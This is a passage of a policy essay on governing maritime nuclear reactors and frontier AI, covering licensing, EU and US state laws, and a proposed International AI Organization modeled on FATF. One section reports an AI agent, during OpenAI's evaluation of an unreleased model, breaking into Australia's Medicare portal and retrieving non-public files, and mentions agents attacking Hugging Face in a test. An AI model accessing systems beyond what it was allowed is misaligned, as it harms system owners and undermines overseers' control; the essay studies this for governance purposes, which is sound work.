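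Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, two countries arranging a transfer of nuclear material choose when responsibility for it passes between them. A state does not become responsible merely because the material travels under its flag. Inspectors cannot count the fuel in a reactor that arrives sealed, so they would need to verify and seal the fuel at the factory. At a factory in Russia or the United States, they can do this only if the government offers access.

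Port states have the most direct control over a nuclear-powered ship. The SOLAS convention requires the flag state to approve the reactor and make its safety assessment available to the countries the ship is due to visit. Those countries can check the ship's nuclear safety certificate and have no general duty to admit the ship. New Zealand has banned nuclear-powered ships since 1987. When Japan's *Mutsu* leaked radiation on a test voyage in 1974, fishermen kept it from returning to port for weeks.

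This gives foreign governments leverage over reactors on ships that they lack over power stations on land. They may need it, because shipowners can choose the country where they register their ships. Liberia has one of the world's largest ship registers and recently joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but it sent neither a report nor a delegation to the 2026 review. To license a reactor, it would need considerable expertise or help from another country's regulator.

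Liability is another obstacle. States agreed a treaty on liability for nuclear ships in 1962, but it never took effect. The Financial Times, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/25/26* (2026), lists port bans and complex liability laws among the reasons commercial shipping has shown little interest in reactors.

### Rewriting a code from 1981

The IMO's 1981 Code of Safety for Nuclear Merchant Ships was written with pressurised water reactors in mind, the most common type on land, but several companies now propose designs with other coolants. In *Revision of the Code of Safety for Nuclear Merchant Ships* (2025), South Korea, the United States and five non-governmental organisations called the code outdated and "a barrier to positive technology developments".

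The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed to revise its code for nuclear ships, and on 26 June 2025 gave the work to its sub-committee on ship design and construction, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Major milestone for nuclear-powered ships*. In January 2026 the sub-committee drew up a plan to have the new code and changes to the SOLAS chapter on nuclear ships ready for adoption in 2030. Air Freight News' *IMO advances plan to update regulations for nuclear ships* (2026) reported that the date may change.

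Delegates disagreed about whether to use goal-based standards, which set the required level of safety and let designers choose how to reach it. Such standards would suit unfamiliar reactors, but they require more judgement from the flag state, and flag states differ greatly in nuclear expertise. London Maritime Academy (2026) reported that delegates did agree on the need to work with the IAEA.

### ATLAS and the limits of the IAEA's role

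The IAEA launched its own initiative, Atomic Technologies Licensed for Applications at Sea (ATLAS), in Washington on 26 August 2026. ATLAS does not issue licences. The IAEA (2026) told member states that it would identify obstacles to using reactors at sea and then establish a framework that "promotes and supports" such reactors. Six project groups are to work on safety, security, safeguards and regulation. They may recommend changes to IAEA standards, but national regulators and the IMO would still have to act on them.

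World Nuclear News' *Multinational support for ATLAS maritime nuclear initiative* lists the 26 countries that signed a statement of support for the initiative. They include Greece, Malta and Singapore, which have large merchant fleets or registers. Russia, which runs the only floating nuclear power plant, did not sign, and neither did China, Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands. If these countries stay out, much of the world's shipping will be registered in states that have not endorsed the initiative.

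The IAEA expects that some designs could be ready in the 2030s. In April 2026 the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety recognised a need to discuss which reactor types the treaty should cover, and asked their officers to consider putting the subject on a future agenda. Their next review meeting is in April 2029. Even if they agreed then to delete "land-based" from the treaty, three quarters of them would have to ratify the amendment.

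Kwong and Dalton (2026), in *A Nuclear Odyssey at Sea*, describe tension between the IAEA and the IMO, each of which approaches reactors at sea according to its own mission. They fear that both organisations could miss important issues, and recommend some deliberate overlap in responsibilities. Shipping companies would resist some of this overlap, such as a requirement to carry several licensed nuclear operators on each ship. Overlap would help most where one authority is weak, for example where a flag state has no nuclear specialists. It would help less if the two organisations wrote conflicting rules for the same reactor.

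The United States has had to divide the work even among its own agencies. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) signed an agreement with the Coast Guard in June 2026 and another with the offshore minerals agency in July, according to Nuclear News' *NRC cooperating with Coast Guard, Marine Minerals Administration* (2026).

### Sharing the review without sharing the decision

Makers of small reactors hope to sell the same design in many countries, but repeating the whole safety review in each one could remove much of the saving from building them in factories. Regulators have begun to share some of the work. The American and Canadian regulators agreed in 2019 to cooperate on small and advanced reactors, and Britain's joined them in 2024. American and Canadian staff have worked together on parts of the review of the BWRX-300, a small reactor designed by GE Hitachi. Each regulator still makes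 its own decision. Canada's licensed construction of the first unit, at Darlington in Ontario, in April 2025.

Regulators from France, Finland and the Czech Republic carried out a joint early review of Nuward, a French reactor design. They compared how each country's rules would apply and published the results in 2023. In 2024 the French utility EDF decided to redesign the reactor, so part of the assessment lost its value. Early reviews carry this risk, but the regulators could still use what they had learned about one another's rules.

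*Facilitating deployment of transportable nuclear power plants* proposes that countries recognise each other's licences for plants that move between them. The World Nuclear Association's *Energizing Progress* also calls for governments to harmonise their rules. A host state could then accept much of the supplier country's review and concentrate on site-specific issues such as storms, collisions and evacuation plans.

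Critics object that relying on a foreign safety review would dilute national responsibility. The Convention on Nuclear Safety makes the state with jurisdiction responsible for a plant's safety, and its government would still have to deal with any accident. Its regulator might also not understand the reactor well enough to notice a problem. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes illustrate the risk, since regulators in other countries had largely accepted the US certification of the aircraft.

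The objection is strong against automatic recognition but weak against sharing analysis. A small regulator that reads a thorough Canadian review will probably make a better decision than one that works alone with few specialists. The regulator must still be able to question the review, inspect the plant and order a shutdown. *Applicability of the Milestones Approach to Deployments of Transportable Nuclear Power Plants* treats having a competent regulator as an obligation of the host state, even when the plant arrives complete from abroad.

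Ships need recognition more than floating plants do, because a cargo ship may visit dozens of ports and cannot wait for a full reactor review at each. Western European regulators have asked for a framework that would make safety assessments consistent across countries, according to World Nuclear News' *WENRA says regulatory framework needed for nuclear shipping*. Even with such a framework, port states would need to know whether the flag state's regulator was competent. In aviation, states can check a foreign regulator's compulsory ICAO audit, but the IAEA reviews nuclear regulators only when their governments invite it.

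## Frontier AI: what national and international authorities now cover

Frontier AI is rarely licensed, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators argue about whether to accept foreign licences. As of December 2026, no country appears to require a licence to train a frontier model. China comes closest to requiring one for release, and the US government has approved individual releases since June without a law written for the purpose. Elsewhere, companies mostly have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and answer to a regulator afterwards.

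### The licence proposed in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an early and detailed case for going further. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all contributors endorsed every claim. The paper gave three reasons for special rules: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control.

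The paper proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a means of enforcement. This could be an authority that punishes breaches, or a licence for deploying a frontier model and "potentially" for developing one. Developers would assess the risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, and repeat the assessment if new abilities were discovered. A licence best addresses the third concern, the spread of models, because a fine cannot recall a model that people have already copied.

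The proposal's weak point was its scope. It covered models that *could* have dangerous abilities, because nobody can be sure which models have them before testing, but it acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a regulation. It suggested starting with models trained on very large amounts of computing power, which is roughly what lawmakers have done.

Governments have since enacted versions of the standards and the reporting duties, but outside China they have enacted hardly anything like the licence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

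### American approvals without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary review of frontier AI models. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before release.

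Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It feared that users could get round Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. HSF Kramer (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not tell American users from foreign ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and the export restriction cut off American users too.

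The department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers on 26 June, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on both models four days later. The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

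OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to a licence. The think tank, which usually opposes the administration, accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model. It objects that Congress never granted this power, that the standards are secret and that a president could use the power to reward friends or punish enemies. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent assessments.

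The licensing label is partly right. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access. OpenAI needed none, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's product at short notice. These cases show that companies comply, but they don't show what standard a model has to meet. A general permit system would also be vulnerable to legal challenge. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argued in June that courts would quickly block such a system unless the administration had existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress.

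### Registration in China and enforcement in Brussels

China regulates the release of AI services to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank that opposes similar vetting in the United States, says this gives the government a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. Registration does work much like a licence, because officials can withhold it. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, and they address political content at least as much as dangerous abilities.

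The European Union has no such licence, but the European Commission has stronger written powers over frontier models than any American state authority. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The maker must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model before its release. The maker must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

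The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order the company that provides it to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies do not need approval before they release a model, so millions of people may already be using it while the Commission is still examining it.

### State laws, an accord and several bills

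In the United States, the binding rules written specifically for frontier AI come from the states. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's version, which starts on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must register with the state by that date, but their models do not need state approval. They must also report critical incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

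Illinois has passed similar requirements, which also start in 2027, and adds an annual independent audit. Tam writes in *United States* that the audits begin in 2028.

The federal government relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds that the vice president and the treasury secretary are members. The force has given developers until 31 December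 to hire external auditors, but the accord alone does not make it illegal to miss that deadline.

Congress may replace some of this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model, close to the licence proposed in 2023. Anthropic has circulated a much narrower draft. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only a federal judge could halt a model under that draft, at the Commerce Department's request, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term threat of over 50 deaths or serious injuries or of damage above $1 billion. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI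 Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican holds the presidency.

### What the international bodies can do

No international body can license, inspect or stop a frontier model. One treaty can bind states, and the other arrangements produce advice, shared methods or talks.

| Body | Can it bind? | Can it inspect? | What it does |
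|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No | No | Experts summarise the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | Governments discuss AI governance |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, the states that ratify it | No | Parties report on how they apply it |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No | No | Government institutes compare and develop tests |
| US–China dialogue | No | No | The two governments talk about AI and its incidents |
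| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Not as proposed so far | No | Would promote access to AI and development |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, including three from Council members. Its parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they can largely choose how to apply this to private companies. The convention does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with those values.

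Some national institutes in the network test frontier models before release, usually with the developer's agreement. The network itself has no right of entry. The dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 includes a channel for AI incidents, which could matter in an emergency, but neither government has given the other the right to inspect its laboratories.

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared it with 14 other AI bodies, treaties and declarations. They scored the emphasis that each places on several principles at 0, 0.5 or 1, and calculated:

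orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN panel and Dialogue 0, the Council of Europe convention −1.5 and the EU AI Act −2. WAICO would admit any sovereign state regardless of its values. The team, mostly based at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established organisation that combines open membership with a development agenda in this way.

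The formula treats safety as the opposite of development, which is debatable. A body that fully embraced all five principles would score +1 and look less interested in safety than one that ignored all five and scored 0. The comparison of institutional structures is more useful. Guey and colleagues gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. As of June 2026, the Council of Europe convention had four points out of five and WAICO had one. WAICO had a name, a host city and a purpose, but no settled way of making decisions.

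### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, while evaluating an unreleased model, OpenAI asked an agent built on it to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The dates are in Australian time, which is why some accounts place the breach on 18 June.

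| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |
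| 24 September | The government's announcement reaches the Australian public |

The incident did little harm. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The incident is still a good test of the rules because the company, the model and the victim's data were in more than one country, and the model was not on sale anywhere.

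a. Who permits the activity? Nobody had to. OpenAI needed no licence to give an unreleased model access to the internet.

b. Who sets the standard? Mainly OpenAI. California's law made it publish a safety framework, but the company writes the framework itself.

c. Who sees the data? At first only OpenAI, and it did not look until August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that it might never have come to light without his company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

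d. Who can stop the activity? OpenAI could have halted the agent. Services Australia could close the portal, and did so 88 days later. Neither the Australian government nor any international body had a ready power to order OpenAI to stop an evaluation running abroad.

e. Who pays for damage? Only ordinary law applies. Australian officials are still considering whether the breach was illegal, which may be hard to establish because computer crimes usually require intent and OpenAI calls the access accidental. The US government does not owe Australia compensation for an AI company's acts in the way that a launching state does for a satellite.

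f. What happens with a non-party? The question hardly arises, because no treaty requires governments or companies to report such incidents to the country affected. Australia's difficulty was with a foreign company, not a state outside a treaty.

Probably nobody had a legal duty to tell Australia. Australia's data breach law places the duty on the organisation that holds the personal information, in this case the victim. California's deadline applies to incidents defined mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, and those reports go to a Californian office. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and a report under the EU's act would have gone to Brussels. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that Kwon described OpenAI's notices as "voluntary actions". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported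 that he apologised at the hearing and supported mandatory reporting of breaches. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay, because any deadline that runs from discovery would have started about 54 days after the breach. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to send the email after recording the incident, so even California's 15-day limit would have saved two weeks. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for improper internet use. It told New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. The Australian rules would do more good if they required monitoring as well as reports, and if they named an office to receive the reports, since the warning of 10 September went to an inbox for tips from the public.

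### Use inside a company, and effects abroad

Most of these laws apply fully only once a company releases a model. The EU's act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The American framework is built around a planned release. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown only if the system is offered to others and the incident happened outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach that prompted the bill, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, began inside such a test with an unreleased model. The Medicare breach would probably fall outside the bill for the same reasons.

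This is a gap in the rules themselves, and California fills a little of it. Its largest developers must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The office learns something about unreleased models this way but cannot order a company to stop using one. The 2023 proposal would have gone further if governments had licensed development, but regulators would then have had to judge a model before anyone knew what it could do.

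When a model trained in one country does harm in another, the gap is usually in enforcement. Australia can claim jurisdiction over a break-in to its own computers, but it needs American help to search an office in San Francisco. Canada was in a similar position after the iron release off Haida Gwaii, except that the company and the ship were within its reach. OpenAI has staff and customers in Australia, which gives the government some leverage over it. A developer with neither could ignore an Australian order with few consequences.

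### The same incident reported several times

For released models, the more common problem is duplicate requirements. From January 2027, a large developer may have to report the same serious incident to New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days, and to Illinois and the European Commission. It must hire an auditor by the end of 2026 to satisfy the White House, and from 2028 it needs an audit that satisfies Illinois. If the Kill Switch Act passes, it will also have to report to the Department of Homeland Security.

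These authorities' requirements overlap but do not conflict. A company can meet all the deadlines by working to the shortest, and one audit could serve several authorities if they agreed on its contents. The laws apply mainly to companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford the paperwork. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. A state would then not have to wait for its own copy, though sharing alone would not release the company from filing one.

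Congress could instead override the states. Anthropic's draft would displace some of their rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new duties in the same areas, but under a summary published in November, stricter state laws would stand. Letting them stand would keep much of the overlap, but it would also keep those laws working if the federal regulator turns out to be weak.

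American and EU requirements could directly conflict. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, and the European Commission demands access to a model to evaluate it, the company could not comply with both. Nobody outside the arrangement can say how likely this is while the text stays secret.

### Whether national law and the EU's reach are enough

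Some people see little need for an international authority. A handful of companies train the most capable models, nearly all of them in the United States or China, so those two governments could regulate almost all of this training. The EU's act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Few developers would give up that market, and many would rather meet one strict standard than build separate models. State laws can spread too. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing its law to affect AI governance around the world, and in November the state published further recommendations to close what it calls a federal oversight "gap" (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). National rules are also much faster to change than treaties such as the London Protocol, whose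 amendment on ocean fertilisation is still not in force.

The argument is strong for models on sale because their developers, like airlines that obey European safety rules, have European business to lose. It is much weaker for an unreleased model, which has no European sales at stake. Canberra also would not have received a report under European law.

Relying on the two home governments also leaves users in other countries without a say. The American order of June 2026 protected American security as American officials saw it, and users elsewhere lost Fable 5 overnight. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the harm to its business. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality. If it can identify foreign users next time, a similar order would cut off only them, and American customers would have less reason to complain.

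National law could still deal with much of the Medicare problem. Australia can require any company that discovers it has entered an Australian system to report promptly, and fine those operating there that fail to do so. It could not make a foreign developer check its test records, which is how OpenAI found the breach, without help from the developer's home government. Smaller countries have the same difficulty and less to offer in return for such help. An agreement between governments to share incident reports would help them, and it would not require a body with licensing powers.

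## Certifying countries rather than companies: the proposed International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge how well each country supervises its AI companies. The IAIO would certify countries, which would go on licensing companies themselves. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and might also stop selling them specialised chips. More than three years later, governments have not created the IAIO.

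### What the IAIO would certify

The IAIO would write minimum standards with national regulators, with input from AI companies because they employ most of the experts. It would then check whether each state had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the IAIO would certify states rather than particular companies or models.

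Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard, under which a state would have to license:

- the development and release of models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ calculations;
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing power for training;
- data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 specialised chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

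The first threshold is a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act. The sketch assumed that leading states would soon adopt licensing or something close to it, but most have not. Neither the United States nor the EU would qualify under this version today. The IAIO could start with rules that more states already have, such as published safety plans and incident reports, but its certificate would then mean much less.

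National regulators would examine the leading companies, so that international staff would not learn their algorithms and training methods and pass them to rival states. A small country without specialists could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for it, though the country would still impose any penalties. Some secrets might leak anyway. To set a sensible computing threshold, for instance, the IAIO would need to know how efficient the best algorithms have become. The proposal suggests copying the way the IAEA handles national intelligence, with a few trusted staff and private briefings, but acknowledges that states would still withhold some information.

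The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, leaving out systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that private companies lead the field (in 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion) and that arms control takes longer to negotiate. They hope that civilian rules will later serve as a model for military ones. Until then, a government could escape the standard by moving a project into its defence ministry.

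The proposal does not specify who would vote on withdrawing a state's certificate, how much warning the state would get, or whether it could appeal. These details matter because withdrawal could lead to import bans in every certified country. For the same reason, a board might hesitate to withdraw a certificate from any large economy.

### A ban that states have to apply

The IAIO could not block trade itself. Each certified state would pass its own law refusing AI products unless every country in the supply chain was certified. Certified states could also refuse to export chips and models to uncertified states.

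In the stronger version of the proposal, passing these laws is a condition of certification, so a state that kept buying from an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. International agreements often fail because each government leaves it to others to punish a breach. Under this rule, punishment would be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement would be harder to launch. If an important market left, others might follow, leaving the remaining members with the weaker version, in which the laws are optional, or with no agreement at all.

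### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

The proposal is modeled partly on ICAO's audits of aviation regulators and partly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries and the European Commission created FATF with eight other members, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank. FATF assessors check countries' laws against 40 recommendations and rate 11 practical outcomes.

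A country that does badly gets time to improve. Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) describes what happens if the country makes too little progress. A regional group drafts an action plan with the country, the government commits to it, and the country goes on the "grey list". The country then reports regularly until it has finished the plan and assessors have visited to confirm that the reforms will last. FATF's members decide by consensus whether to remove the country from the list.

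FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories in June, including Kuwait, Kenya, Haiti and Vietnam. Four of them left the list in October. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms*, one of the four, Côte d'Ivoire, had joined the list two years earlier and had since improved bank supervision and access to information on who owns companies. A separate "black list" contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

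FATF cannot fine a country or close its banks. Its lists have an effect because banks in other countries use them to assess risk. A New York bank that holds an account for a Kenyan bank, for example, may ask more questions about payments or decide not to keep the account. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* points out that grey-listing alone does not require American banks to run extra checks on every customer connected to the country. FATF goes further with Iran and North Korea, which are on its black list, and asks governments to take countermeasures against them.

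### Whether listing changes laws or conduct

There is fairly good evidence that listed countries change their laws. By October 2024, FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly identified 112 of them. Of these, 85 had made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence service. Trager and colleagues cite FATF's figure that 76 per cent of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Neither figure has a comparison group, and FATF itself decides when a country has reformed. But a government that passes a law to complete an agreed action plan is probably responding at least partly to the list.

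Researchers disagree about why governments respond to being listed. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors restrict capital to listed countries, which pushes them to comply. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, call the evidence for this mixed and rerun the models behind it. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found that listing was associated with worse results on several economic measures, mainly between 2008 and 2015, but with better results on some measures later. It warns against treating these correlations as causal. The effect of listing is also hard to isolate because little may change on the day itself. The development bank's study notes that banks may react while the evaluation is still under way.

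If governments respond mainly to embarrassment, the IAIO could achieve something just by publishing its findings, but if they respond to lost money, it needs the import ban.

The evidence that listing changes conduct is much weaker. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. These countries have few inspectors and little money, so the figure is a poor guide to richer ones. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* describes a statistical model in which terrorism was still rising in countries three years after they were listed. Listing may still have helped, since FATF tends to list countries with serious problems, where terrorism might otherwise have risen faster.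 Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to measure.

### Audits of flag states and inspections in port

In shipping, officials can inspect the ship itself, a check that FATF lacks. The flag state certifies the ship under rules agreed at the IMO, and IMO auditors examine how well the flag state does its job. Port officials can board a foreign ship, compare its condition with its certificates and detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. Under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, European and Canadian port authorities share inspection results and consider a flag's record when choosing which ships to inspect.

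The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has no enforcement powers of its own. Trager and colleagues describe it as a clearing house for information that governments use in their own ports. If a state falls below key standards, other countries may refuse or detain its ships, and foreign ships that have called at its ports may face delays elsewhere. This pressures the flag state through shipowners, who can move their ships to another country's register.

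An inspector can see that a ship's hull is corroded even if the ship has a valid certificate. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for the importing country to test the model itself, which the European Commission already has the power to do. The proposal allows leading states to run their own checks on other countries, as the FAA does in aviation. However, Trager and colleagues warn that making foreign inspection of companies a condition of trade would be controversial and could make the IAIO's certificate less valuable.

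### A certified country and two outsiders

Suppose country A is certified and has a large market. Countries B and C are uncertified, and B is small while C is large. The invented figures below show what B and C would lose and save each year by remaining uncertified.

| $ million a year | B (small) | C (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on sales to certified countries | 800 | 20,000 |
| Value of chips from certified countries | 300 | 5,000 |
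| **Lost by staying out** | **1,100** | **25,000** |
| Cost of meeting the standard | 100 | 2,000 |
| Value of freedom from the standard | 200 | 40,000 |
| **Saved by staying out** | **300** | **42,000** |

Country B would seek a certificate, because staying out would cost it $1.1 billion and save it only $300 million. It could reduce the cost of meeting the standard by letting the IAIO monitor its companies. Country C would stay out, although it would lose far more money than B would by doing so, because it makes many of its own chips, has a large home market, and highly values developing AI quickly and without foreign scrutiny.

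A is better protected against badly supervised AI, and its companies no longer compete at home with rivals that skip safety tests. But A also pays more for goods it used to buy from B and C, and its exporters may face retaliation from C.

C can also weaken the sanction on B. If C buys enough from B to replace three quarters of B's lost profit, and supplies all the chips B needs, B loses only $200 million by staying out. That is less than the $300 million it saves, so B no longer has a financial reason to join, even though A has not changed its rules.

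The sanction could also fail if certified states stopped supporting it. If A's hospitals and factories depended on C's models, A would want an exemption. Under the stronger version of the proposal, A would have to persuade the other certified states to change the rules or give up its certificate. If A left, the certified market would shrink and every outsider would have less reason to join.

### Finding the AI in a product

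A customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues point to forestry, where certified businesses keep records of wood as they trade it, and to technical marks that record a digital file's origin. They concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. The marks may help with images or documents, but it is usually impossible to tell from a line of program code which model wrote it.

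The proposed import rule is also very broad, because it would require any AI involved in developing a product to have been trained in a certified country. Read literally, the rule would require a certified country to turn away a car if one engineer had consulted a chatbot trained in an uncertified country. A workable ban would have to be narrower, perhaps covering AI services sold across borders and products with a model running inside them. Even then, customs could not stop a company from downloading an open-weight model (one whose files anybody can copy) and running it on its own servers.

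*Beyond Training* (2026) considers monitoring AI models in use as a control point. It treats FATF's system as the closest parallel because banks check customers and report suspicious payments, and cloud companies could do something similar for AI. The paper adds that the financial system limits evasion only because countries coordinate, so AI monitoring would probably need an international body too.

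Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods and few companies make them. In January 2025 the United States introduced a rule that gave 18 close allies preferential access and capped imports of computing power for all other countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the rule's critics included allies placed in the middle tier. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. An IAIO certificate would give countries a clearer way to earn better access than a list of allies does, if exporting governments were willing to honor it.

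### Whether trade law allows the ban

Trager and colleagues argue that the bans could comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which let governments restrict trade to protect life and health or their essential security. The restrictions must not be arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A WTO panel may also apply a necessity test, which weighs how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

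The weak point is the ban on a whole country, which would shut out careful companies along with reckless ones. The exporting country could argue that testing each product would restrict trade less. The United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* favours a similar arrangement, in which countries recognise certificates given to AI systems that meet strong standards. The IAIO's defenders could answer that a product test may miss dangers that appear after release, and that someone has to supervise the company afterwards. Trager and colleagues accept that the outcome would depend on how governments design the controls.

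They also expect an international standard to help, because the WTO's agreement on technical barriers favours national rules based on such standards. Under that agreement, a body is international only if it is open to all WTO members, so an IAIO that began as a small club would have a weaker case unless other countries could join. A government could instead cite national security, but its trading partners could use the same argument against it.

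### Who writes the standard, and who only appears to follow it

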